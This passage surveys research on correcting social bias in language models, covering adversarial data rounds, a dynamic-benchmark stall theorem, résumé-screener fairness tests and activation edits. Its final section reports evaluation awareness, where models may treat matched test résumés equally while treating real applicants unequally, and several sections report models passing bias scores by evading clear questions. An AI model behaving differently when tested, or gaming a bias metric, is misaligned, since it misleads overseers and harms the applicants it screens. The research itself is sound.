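HateCheck, the closest thing the project has to an anchor set, shows separately how the corrections affected hateful and harmless text. To build it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) listed 59 abilities that a hate-speech classifier should have. They kept 29 that they could test with clear right answers, leaving out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them.

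Their results for the classifiers of the time show why the harmless sentences matter. Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google, caught 96.4% of hateful sentences with negation, such as one saying that some group's lives do not matter. But it was right on only 3.8% of harmless sentences with negation, such as one saying that no member of the group deserves to die. It flagged nearly all the sentences of both kinds, so a test with only hateful sentences would have made it look excellent.

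The fourth target model in *Learning from the Worst* correctly classified 95% of HateCheck's hateful entries and 93% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 48% for Perspective. The second target model temporarily got worse on harmless text, possibly because of the mix of labels. In round one, 65% of the entries were hateful, compared with 22% in the public datasets, so training on extra copies of those entries may have made the model more likely to label text as hateful. The later rounds were half hateful and half harmless.

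The balance of errors then moved the other way. The table shows how often annotators tricked each target model.

| Percentage of entries that tricked the target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless entries | 64.6 | 38.9 | 20.5 | 23.7 |
| Hateful entries | 49.2 | 29.7 | 35.1 | 31.7 |
| All entries | 54.7 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 27.7 |

After round two, the overall error rate fell only because the models handled harmless text better. Hateful entries fooled the last two target models slightly more often than the second one. This was partly because the annotators wrote more indirect hostility in the later rounds, which the models misclassified more often than open threats. Still, a developer who tracked only the overall error rate would have missed that the models had stopped improving on hateful text.

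### Corrections without a right answer

For the résumé screener, the developer can't supply the right decision, but can train the model to give the same answer whichever name appears. Lan and colleagues use this idea in their method, HEIMAT. After it has built prompts that differ only in words for demographic groups, HEIMAT trains the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_i \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j\right)$$

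Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for each possible next word after prompt $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $p_i$ is from the average over all $n$ prompts. The loss is zero when the group makes no difference to the prediction. Reducing the loss can also remove differences that are accurate. For example, Lan and colleagues note that Christians are more likely than people of other religions to be in a church.

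They corrected several models for gender and race only, then measured nine kinds of bias with CrowS-Pairs. This benchmark pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one and measures how often the model assigns the stereotyped one a higher probability. The ideal score is 50%. The table shows seven of the nine for BERT and for CamemBERT, a French model.

| Bias | BERT before | BERT after | CamemBERT before | CamemBERT after |
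|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (corrected) | 58.0 | 50.0 | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| Race (corrected) | 58.1 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 41.7 |
| Religion | 71.4 | 43.8 | 65.2 | 62.6 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9 | 45.2 | 52.8 | 48.4 |
| Nationality | 62.9 | 64.2 | 62.5 | 37.9 |
| Age | 55.2 | 63.2 | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| Disability | 61.7 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 77.3 |

Some untargeted biases became much smaller, such as BERT's on religion. Others grew, including BERT's on age and CamemBERT's on disability. The correction moved CamemBERT's race score from 3 points on one side of the ideal to 8 points on the other. BERT's average on GLUE barely changed, from 79.2 to 79.1, so these changes in bias did not show up on an ordinary language test.

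HEIMAT makes a single pass and doesn't build new prompts from the corrected model's associations. A second round could do that, but it would need to cover age and disability as well as gender and race to find these side effects.

### Side effects on other biases

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for such side effects in ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They aimed four correction methods at one bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession), then measured all four biases. One method adds an instruction to the prompt, and another, BiasEdit, makes small changes to the model's weights. The other two look for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", and remove it:

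$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

where $h$ is the activation and $v$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction. One of them does this at a single layer of the network and the other at the last five.

The researchers used StereoSet, a benchmark that offers three ways to continue a sentence: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. The stereotype score $SS$ is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score $LMS$ is the percentage on which it prefers at least one of the two to the unrelated sentence. The main result combines them:

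$$\text{ICAT} = LMS \times \frac{\min(SS,\, 100-SS)}{50}$$

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 combinations of model, method and target. The combined score became significantly worse in 31.5% of the measurements for the other three biases.

A lower combined score doesn't always mean more bias, however. If a model's stereotype score stays at 60 while its language score drops from 95 to 85, the combined score falls from 76 to 68 even though the bias hasn't changed. The stereotype scores alone show many cases in which the targeted bias shrank and another grew, but the 31.5% also includes cases in which the model simply got worse at language.

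BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs, but the other three methods did so in only 35% to 45%. Some of the harm therefore came from corrections that had failed to lower the targeted score. The study used only 78 StereoSet items on religion, so a change on one item moves that score by more than a point. This may partly explain why religion showed the largest side effects in both directions.

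Chand and colleagues suggest that the biases affect each other because a model learns from text in which religion, race, gender and work often occur together, and so represents them with overlapping features. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Whatever the cause, a developer who corrects a screener for gender should also check it for race, age and disability before releasing it.

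### Checking for overcorrection during training

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, try to avoid both problems by correcting all four StereoSet biases together and checking for overcorrection. Their method, BiasUnlearn, trains the model to make stereotyped sentences less likely and their opposites more likely, while keeping its predictions on unrelated text close to the original. During training, it measures the stereotype score on development data. If the score for one bias falls below 50, it swaps the two sets of sentences for that bias, so that training pushes the score back up.

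BiasUnlearn lowered Llama 3 8B's overall stereotype score from 67.7 to 51.7, and its language score by only 0.4 points. BiasEdit lowered the same model's stereotype score to 45.2, past the ideal of 50, and its language score by 26 points. BiasUnlearn also brought the model's score close to 50 on CrowS-Pairs, which wasn't part of the training. The religion score on that benchmark fell from 74.3 to 52.4.

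BiasUnlearn responds to the current state of the model, as the loop does, but it reuses the same kinds of sentences and doesn't look for new failures. Its swapping rule also depends on an average. A model that always prefers the stereotype for half the groups and the opposite for the other half would score exactly 50, so the rule would not correct it.

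## Why repeated rounds can stop helping

Wallace and colleagues saw gains over 20 rounds, but the fourth hate-speech classifier in *Learning from the Worst* did no better than the third. Tired writers or harder material could explain such a stall. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved that the loop can stall even if everyone does their job perfectly. In their theory, writers find every error and every label is right, but for some problems the model still makes a few errors after any number of rounds.

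### The loop in mathematical form

The theory starts with a data distribution $D$, which consists of all the items that matter and how often each one comes up. Every item $x$ has a right answer $f(x)$. The risk of a model $h$ is the probability that it gets a random item from $D$ wrong:

$$R_D(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[h(x) \neq f(x)\right]$$

A model that fails 20 out of 800 equally common items has a risk of 0.025.

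The learner is whatever turns a dataset into a model, including the developers and their training methods. It is accurate to within $\epsilon$ if its model's risk on the dataset is at most $\epsilon$ above the lowest possible risk. The theory assumes that a model with no errors exists, so a learner with $\epsilon = 0.1$ may get up to 10% of its dataset wrong, and the errors can fall anywhere in the dataset.

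Each round then has three steps:

1. The learner trains a model $h_t$ on the current dataset $D_t$.
2. Writers return $\overline{D}_t$, which contains every item in $D$ that $h_t$ gets wrong, in the same proportions as in $D$.
3. The next dataset combines the original data $D_0$ with the errors of every model so far, in equal parts:

$$D_{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+2}\left(D_0 + \overline{D}_0 + \overline{D}_1 + \dots + \overline{D}_t\right)$$

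The third model, for example, trains on equal parts original data, errors of the first model and errors of the second. Shirali and colleagues count every trained model as a round, so their "three rounds" are a starting model and two corrections. They also treat each dataset as infinitely large, which removes sampling error.

The aim is to get the risk well below $\epsilon$. A model that is right 95% of the time can still do badly in practice if the other 5% contains the cases people need.

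### Why a perfect learner never repeats an error

Suppose first that $\epsilon = 0$, so that every model gets its whole dataset right and makes errors only on items the dataset leaves out. If the first model gets the closed-shop sentence wrong, the writers find it and add it to every later dataset, so no later model can get it wrong. The same holds for every other error.

It follows that no two models ever share an error. A majority vote of three models is wrong only if at least two are wrong about the same item, so the vote is always right.

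The latest model can still fail on an item that no dataset has included yet, but only a limited number of models can have a high risk. Every model with a risk above some level $\alpha$ adds more than $\alpha$ of $D$ to the data that later models get right. Since all of $D$ adds up to 1, there can be at most $1/\alpha$ such models. For example, at most 20 models can have a risk above 5%, but the proof doesn't show which ones, and the latest could be one of them.

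### Three rounds with an imperfect learner

Real learners make some errors on their own training data. To see what the vote can still guarantee, assume that the original dataset matches $D$. (If it doesn't, the guarantee gets weaker as the two move apart.)

The first model gets at most $\epsilon$ of $D$ wrong. Half of the second model's dataset consists of the first model's errors. Even if all of the second model's own errors fall in that half, it can fail at most $2\epsilon$ of it. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most $2\epsilon \times \epsilon = 2\epsilon^2$ of $D$. By the same reasoning, the limit is $3\epsilon^2$ for the first and third models and $6\epsilon^2$ for the second and third. The vote fails only where two models do, so

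$$R_D(\text{vote}) \leq 2\epsilon^2 + 3\epsilon^2 + 6\epsilon^2 = 11\epsilon^2$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this guarantees a risk of at most 0.0011, about a ninth of the 0.01 allowed for one model. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it gives 0.11, which is worse than the first model's guarantee of 0.1. The bound is slightly looser than necessary because the proof assumes each model can use its full error allowance in several places at once. Without that assumption, the same argument gives $6\epsilon^2$, or 0.06 when $\epsilon = 0.1$.

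### How old errors come back

Progress may stop after the third round. Shirali and colleagues prove that for some problems, the risk of the vote stays at or above $\epsilon^2/8$ no matter how many rounds follow. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this lower bound is 0.00125, or one item in 800.

The proof constructs an example with exactly those numbers. It has 800 equally common items, one of which is hard. Each of the first 20 models gets the hard item wrong, along with 19 items that no other model gets wrong. The hard item is therefore one twentieth of each model's errors. In every round, writers find the hard item and add it to the dataset along with 19 others, so its share never reaches 5%. A learner that is allowed a 10% error rate can keep getting it wrong forever. Having the models vote doesn't help, because they all give the same wrong answer to it.

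The old errors can also return at the 21st model. Its dataset has 21 equal parts, and the first model's errors make up only one of them, or 4.8%. The new model can get that whole part wrong, along with the hard item in the other parts, and still have an error of only about 9.4% on the dataset. It can therefore be an exact copy of the first model, with all 20 of its original errors. Later models can then repeat the earlier ones in turn, in which case further rounds bring no improvement.

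Shirali and colleagues call this a form of catastrophic forgetting. The old failures stay in the dataset, but each new round makes them a smaller share of it. Reweighting the rounds doesn't solve this, because giving one round more weight takes weight away from the others. The theorem covers any choice of weights, including the hundred copies of round two that the hate-speech researchers used.

This can happen even when the type of model isn't very flexible. The main proof uses a type that can give 800 items any combination of labels, but a second proof establishes a similar floor with far simpler models.

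### Designs with a lower floor

The layered design runs the three-round loop three times. The developer runs the first loop and takes the vote of its three models. Writers then look for errors in that vote, and those errors go into the starting dataset of the second loop. The third loop starts with the errors from both earlier votes. The final answer is a vote of the three votes, so it requires nine models.

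This can reduce the risk to the order of $\epsilon^3$. The first vote is wrong on about $\epsilon^2$ of the items, and the second loop trains on those errors, so its vote repeats only about a fraction $\epsilon$ of them. The three loops have to run one after another because separate teams might all find the same weaknesses.

The table gives the results as percentages. A guarantee is the highest risk the proof allows for any problem, and a floor is a level the risk never drops below for some problems.

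| | $\epsilon = 10\%$ | $\epsilon = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| One model, guarantee | 10 | 1 |
| Vote of three models, guarantee ($11\epsilon^2$) | 11 | 0.11 |
| Simple loop with any number of models, floor ($\epsilon^2/8$) | 0.125 | 0.00125 |
| Layered design, guarantee ($543\epsilon^3$) | 54.3 | 0.0543 |
| Layered design, floor ($\epsilon^3/2$) | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

The factor of 543 makes the layered guarantee useless at $\epsilon = 10\%$. At 1%, it is about half the guarantee for three models but requires three times as many models. It drops below the simple loop's floor only when $\epsilon$ is under about 0.023%, so the advantage is proven only for error rates far below those of any model in the experiments so far. A tighter proof might raise that threshold.

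Another option is to let the model itself grow. In boosting, a standard machine-learning technique, each round trains a small model on data that gives more weight to the current errors, then adds it to a weighted vote. Shirali and colleagues show that the risk after $t$ rounds is at most

$$e^{-(1-2\epsilon)^2 t/2}$$

This goes to zero even though the learner is still imperfect. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it falls below 0.00125 after 21 rounds, so the floor comes from the way the loop stores and mixes errors. But boosting has to recalculate the weight of every possible item after each round, including those the model already gets right, and nobody can do that for all the sentences people might write.

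### Simulations with photos and sentence pairs

The worst case might be too contrived to occur in practice. To check, Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photos in ten categories, and on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. They first trained a small neural network on each dataset and kept only the items it got right, so they knew a network of the same design could label all of them correctly.

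The loop then ran 100 times on the photos and 50 times on the sentence pairs, with each new network starting from different random values. A program replaced the writers and gave more weight to the items the latest network got wrong. The vote's error stayed above zero on both datasets, although zero was possible.

Some runs ended with more errors than others, and the researchers looked for an early sign of this. In the theoretical example, the vote makes every error that two models share. To measure how close each run came to that pattern, the researchers took the errors that two networks shared and calculated what fraction the vote also made. After four rounds on the photos, this fraction had a correlation of 0.46 with the vote's error at round 25. On the sentence pairs, the correlation was 0.68 after six rounds. The vote's own error at the same early points was not significantly correlated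 with its later error (0.18 for the photos and −0.27 for the sentence pairs).

A developer can use this result without accepting the rest of the theory. The overall error rate after a few rounds may be a poor guide to where the loop will end up, so it is worth keeping a list of the items that several versions have failed.

Shirali and colleagues also conclude that good runs stay good, because the spread between runs hardly changes from round to round. But the spread would look the same if runs kept changing rank, and the weak correlation between early and final error suggests that many did.

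The networks were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 adjustable values, and the researchers measured errors on the same items used for training. The simulations show that the stall can happen without a specially built example, but they can't show how soon a large language model would stall.

### Disputed labels fill the dataset

So far, every item has had a right answer. Shirali and colleagues also consider the case where a share $\delta$ of the items have random labels, a simple way to represent questions on which annotators disagree.

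Suppose 10% of items are labeled by coin toss and $\epsilon = 0.01$. Any model gets half of these random labels wrong, which is 5% of all items. The first model gets at most another 1% wrong on ordinary items, so at least 83% of its errors are on randomly labeled items. The second dataset is half original data and half these errors, so at least 47% of it is randomly labeled. The second model can get up to 2% of the ordinary items wrong, so at least 71% of its errors are on randomly labeled items, and the third dataset is at least 55% randomly labeled.

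The writers are not at fault, because they were asked for items on which the model disagrees with the label, and a model will always disagree with some labels that are random. The theorem applies when $\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, so the problem gets more serious as models improve. A model trained on such a dataset can also get worse on ordinary items, because they make up a shrinking share of its training data.

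Checkers keep some disputed items out, but a test of social bias will always have many of them. Retraining can fix clear failures, such as a missed open threat, but it can't make a classifier satisfy both sides when people disagree about who belongs to a protected group, as they did over migrants in the German hate-speech project. After several rounds, disputed cases may make up much of the test, and a change in the score may only mean that the classifier has moved from one side's definition to the other's.

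The theorem doesn't cover the résumé screener, whose items have no right answer, but something similar can happen. If a developer corrects the effects everyone agrees are unfair, more of the remaining effects will be disputed ones, such as the preference for Spanish speakers. The screener could then appear to have stopped improving when people simply disagree about what it should do.

Some newer benchmarks revise their labels as well as their questions. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for factual accuracy, does this through repeated audits of its answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a way to find suspicious questions from the pattern of models' answers and send them to experts. The method assumes that a single average score is enough to describe how good a model is, so a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass looks suspicious. That assumption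 is risky for a bias test, because newer hiring models have shown biases that an older one didn't, and a question that reveals such a bias would produce the same pattern. An expert should therefore check each flagged question before anyone deletes it. Neither method can settle a dispute over what counts as unfair.

### What the theorems leave out

The three-round guarantee applies to the vote, but developers usually release the latest model. The proof limits the third model's own risk only to $3\epsilon$, three times the limit for the first. The floor, however, also applies to the latest model, because the theorem covers every way of weighting the vote, including one that ignores all the earlier models.

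The floor is also a worst-case result. A learner that stays within its error allowance can get stuck on some problems, but the result doesn't show how common those problems are. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says only that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

Shirali and colleagues argue that assuming perfect writers makes their negative results stronger, since real writers miss errors. This is true if writers miss errors at random. But writers in the theory must return errors in their natural proportions, and some real writers can do better by not doing so. In the example with 800 items, a writer who noticed that every model failed the hard item could write 50 variations of it. Once those made up more than 10% of the dataset, the learner could no longer fail them all. The developer would need to compare failures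 across rounds to find that item.

Low average risk can also hide a bias against a small group. If a group appears in a share $g$ of the items, the error rate on those items can be as high as

$$\min\left(1, \frac{R_D(h)}{g}\right)$$

For three models with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the guarantee of 0.0011 allows the vote to fail on up to 0.11% of all items. If 1% of the items in a hate-speech test are about a particular group, the vote could fail on 11% of them. If only one item in 1,000 is about the group, the vote could fail on every one. A developer who wants a guarantee for that group has to treat its items as a separate distribution and run the loop on them alone.

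The gains that Wallace and colleagues found over 20 rounds are consistent with this. A floor for some problems still allows steady progress on others. Their best model also got 15.6% of the final test wrong. Even if their learner's $\epsilon$ was as high as 0.16, the floor would be about 0.3%, so the model still had plenty of room to improve.

By the same arithmetic, the floor is unlikely to have caused the stalls in earlier experiments, although Shirali and colleagues present their theory as a causal explanation of them. Annotators still tricked the last two hate-speech classifiers with nearly 28% of their entries, and a stall caused by the floor would probably occur at a much lower rate. Disputed labels and the changes in the annotators' work between rounds could have contributed.

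## Whether the bias is gone or only the tested form of it

Suppose a developer corrects the résumé screener until a new round of name swaps finds no difference between Black and White applicants. The screener may have stopped using race, or it may have learned to ignore names while still responding to other signs of race. A model can also pass the test by giving neutral answers whenever a sensitive topic comes up. It can also pass while favouring the group it used to disfavour, if the test measures only bias against that group.

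### Four explanations of a passed test

A probe is one way to test for a bias, such as changing the name on a résumé. Probe avoidance means that a model passes the probes developers used to correct it but still shows the bias on other probes.

To tell probe avoidance from a real improvement, a developer can change the cue, for example from a name to a college, or add realistic context, such as a description of the employer. The developer can also ask questions that the text clearly answers, or block the attribute inside the model. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation.

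| Explanation | New cue | Realistic context | Unambiguous question | Blocking the attribute inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model no longer uses the attribute | No gap | No gap | Correct answers for every group | Decisions hardly change |
| Probe avoidance | The old gap returns | The old gap may return | Errors that fit the stereotype | The returned gap shrinks |
| Evasion | No gap if the model notices the topic, otherwise the old gap | The old gap may return where the topic is less obvious | "Unknown", although the text has the answer | Neutral answers become rarer |
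| Overcorrection | A gap in the opposite direction | A gap in the opposite direction | Errors that go against the stereotype | The reversed gap shrinks |

These predictions are only a guide. More than one probe can miss a model's bias, and blocking an attribute can disturb unrelated parts of the model.

A model can also treat groups equally because it is bad at its task. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screeners, found models that looked neutral only because they couldn't tell candidates apart. A developer should therefore check that the corrected screener still prefers strong résumés to weak ones.

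### Résumé tests with company details

A model that screens job applicants can pass a name test with a simple prompt but fail when the prompt resembles a real vacancy. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed this with real résumés from IT workers. They dropped nine very long résumés from a set of 120 and made copies of the rest with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was a warning against favouring candidates by race "regardless of direction".

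The simple test followed earlier studies and gave no details about the employer. In the realistic test, the prompt named a company, such as Meta, and included text about its culture from its careers page. The table shows the acceptance rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The negative number means that the rate was higher for White candidates.

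| Model | Simple test | With Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |

The gap reached almost 15 points with some individual instructions. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Both preferences persisted with details from General Motors and Palantir, and after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

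Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the gap in the commercial models. Karvonen and Marks describe the gap as gone, but it still averages 3.8 points for GPT-4o in their full results. When the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants, the gap was 4.6 points for GPT-4o and more than 7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a résumé from "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker". It noted the candidate's military background both times, but treated the skills as transferable only for Williams.

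The simple test may miss some bias because it is too easy. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in that test and only 40% with Meta's details, and a model that accepts nearly everyone makes few borderline decisions that race could change. But this can't be the whole explanation. With one of the instructions, GPT-4o accepted about 69% of both White and Black candidates in the simple test. With the same instruction and Meta's details, it accepted 57.5% of White and 64.6% of Black candidates.

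So these models had not stopped using race. The direction of the gap suggests overcorrection, and Arcuschin and colleagues found a gap in the same direction when they reused these résumés. But Karvonen and Marks did not compare model versions before and after a correction, so their results can't show what caused the preference. All the prompts in their results include an instruction against bias, so it is also unclear how large the gaps would have been without one.

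### An edit that makes race and gender neutral

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the four open models from using race and gender at all:

1. They ran each model on short synthetic scenarios from an earlier study, in which the person's race or gender varied.
2. At each layer of the network, they averaged the model's activations for each group and took the difference. After scaling this by how much each activation normally varies, they had a direction that separates the groups.
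3. They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model screened résumés, they moved its activations to the midpoint, whatever the résumé suggested about the candidate.

In symbols, the edit replaces an activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - \sum_{d} \left(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\right) u_d$$

where $d$ stands for race or gender, $u_d$ is the direction (with length 1), $\langle v, u_d\rangle$ is the activation's position along it, and $b_d$ is the midpoint. The method that Chand and colleagues tested moves the activation to zero instead. When Karvonen and Marks tried that, the Gemma 3 models could no longer produce valid answers.

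They also tested a cue that the edit had not used, by removing the names and adding one line to each résumé about membership in a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The table uses Meta's details throughout and the same measure as before.

| Model | Names, with the edit | Colleges, no edit | Colleges, with the edit |
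|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The edit kept the average gap below 2.5 points in every test, including one with General Motors' details and the demand for the top 10%. It had little effect on general knowledge in three of the models, but Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark.

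Some gaps are larger than the averages suggest because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With Meta's details, the edited Mistral model favoured White candidates by 3.2 and 1.8 points under two of the instructions, and Black candidates by 0.9 and 1.8 points under the other two. The edited Gemma 3 12B accepted women 5.4 points more often than men under one instruction and men 3.2 points more often under another. Some of this is probably chance, since one decision changes a group's acceptance rate by almost half a point.

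An edit can also equalize acceptance rates in different ways. Before the edit, Mistral accepted about 34% of White and 46% of Black candidates, and afterwards it accepted about 33% of both. Gemma 3 12B went from accepting 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates to accepting about 67% of both. Removing a preference for Black candidates would not by itself raise both rates above 59%, so the edit also made Gemma more lenient.

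The college result is good evidence against simple probe avoidance, because the edit did more than hide names. But the edit may also have acted on something other than race. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region, and their best evidence that the gap concerned race is that the race edit reduced it. This is good evidence only if the race direction contains little information about prestige or region, which their experiments don't check.

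Tests of two cues are also limited evidence that the bias is gone. The study covered only Black and White candidates, men and women, and IT jobs. The edit removes what the model represents along one direction per attribute, and the same information may remain elsewhere in the network.

Researchers met this problem earlier with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in older language systems. They removed a gender direction so that words such as "nurse" were no longer closer to "she" than to "he". This removed the form of bias that the standard test measured, but in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg found that words with the same stereotype were still close to one another, so a classifier could recover much of the bias.

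### "Unknown" as an answer to clear questions

A model can also lower its bias score by declining to answer. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, found this with BBQ, the benchmark that mixes ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, with questions that the text answers. BBQ's bias score for the clear questions is

$$s = 2\left(\frac{\text{answers that fit the stereotype}}{\text{all answers except "unknown"}}\right) - 1$$

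A score of 0 means no bias. A model that answers "unknown" to 80 out of 100 clear questions and splits the other 20 evenly scores 0, even though it got at least 80 wrong.

The researchers tried several ways of prompting models to avoid bias. One added a short phrase meant to draw on what the model had learned about bias, and another instructed the model to reason about bias step by step. The table shows the results as percentages.

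| Model and prompt | Ambiguous questions: correct | Clear questions: correct | Clear questions: "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary prompt | 35.9 | 77.3 | 13.4 |
| Mistral 7B, added phrase | 90.0 | 17.1 | 77.1 |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning about bias | 85.3 | 37.1 | 54.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, ordinary prompt | 78.6 | 89.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, added phrase | 93.2 | 52.7 | 44.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, reasoning about bias | 98.0 | 71.5 | 26.8 |

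With the added phrase, Mistral appeared almost unbiased on the ambiguous questions. But it also began giving the same neutral answer to most of the questions that had a clear answer, as we would expect if it were evading the questions.

Yang and colleagues then removed "unknown" from the list of options. Mistral's accuracy on the clear questions rose to 66.4% with the added phrase, still far below the 87.8% it scored with an ordinary prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo still declined to answer 27% of the clear questions when it reasoned about bias. But the debiasing prompts slightly improved Llama 2 7B's accuracy once "unknown" was removed.

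These models are old and mostly small. The researchers saw similar evasion in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B on another benchmark, but that doesn't show how often current large models do it. A developer can check for evasion by reporting accuracy on clear questions next to the bias score.

### Prompts that leave or reverse a stereotype

Other prompts reduce bias very little or reverse it. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to decide which person the pronoun refers to, and the grammar settles this in only half of the sentences.

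For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They averaged these differences, ignoring direction. They also correlated the pattern of differences across occupations with the model's bias when it continued the text without a task prompt. A correlation of 1 means the same pattern and −1 means the reverse.

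The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The two accuracy columns cover only the unambiguous sentences.

| Prompt | Average bias (%) | Correct when the answer fits the stereotype (%) | Correct when it goes against the stereotype (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 98.4 | 91.5 | 0.98 |
| Explain possible stereotypes first | 29.0 | 98.4 | 89.6 | 0.97 |
| Answer with neutral placeholders first | 5.7 | 91.4 | 89.3 | 0.69 |
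| State that "all" workers defy the stereotype | 18.1 | 80.5 | 95.4 | −0.62 |
| State that "most" workers defy the stereotype | 9.3 | 95.4 | 96.6 | −0.47 |

Explaining the stereotypes made no real difference. The statements in the last two rows were like "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women". The stronger version cut the average bias by about a third, but it overcorrected, and the model now did worse when the right answer fitted the stereotype. A developer who looked only at the average would have recorded an improvement.

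The placeholder method worked best but reduced accuracy somewhat. It replaces the sensitive words with neutral ones when posing the question, then restores the original text. In the other three models, the pattern of bias hardly changed under this method, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.95.

The correlation can stay high even when the bias shrinks. If a correction halved the bias for every occupation, the pattern would stay the same and the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B, an ordinary task prompt alone reduced the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, while the pattern barely changed. Sivakumar and colleagues show that stereotypes persist after prompting, but the correlations can't measure how much harm remains.

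### Overt and covert bias

Bias is overt if it appears when a prompt names a group directly, and covert if it appears only when the group comes up indirectly. A correction can reduce one without reducing the other.

The prompts in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) could signal race through African American English without stating it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) summarises this work as showing that models respond more favourably to a group when it is stated than when it is signalled indirectly. A test that states each applicant's race could therefore find no prejudice in a model that penalises some applicants for their dialect.

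Bai and colleagues found a similar difference in word associations in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). Their test resembles one that psychologists use for people. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) describes an adapted version, in which a model divides a list of positive and negative words between two social groups. A model that rejects a stereotype when asked about it may still give most of the negative words to one group. This is weaker evidence of harm than a biased hiring decision, because a model's word associations may not affect how it screens applicants.

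*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) uses indirect cues to test for bias in hiring. The researchers added sociocultural markers to anonymised résumés and had 18 models compare each one with its unmarked original. Since the qualifications are the same, the marked résumé should win half the time. The extra line might make any résumé look fuller, so it is also worth comparing win rates across groups. The markers come from common stereotypes, and if developers train on them, this becomes another test that the models have already seen.

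### Models that recognise a bias test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable models can often tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A résumé screener with this ability might treat matched applications equally because they look like a test, but treat real applicants unequally.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they stated that they were in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then changed its internal activations so that it behaved as it did with real users.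 An outside auditor usually can't do this, because it requires access to the model's internals.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that models' choices about gender changed when the prompt looked more like an evaluation.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how models distribute charitable aid. According to Vohra and Ravikiran, differences between groups were several times larger when the test was disguised. The increase was smaller in the one ranking result they recalculated, where the disadvantage for Asian claimants rose from 0.050 rank positions in the open test to 0.075 in the disguised one.

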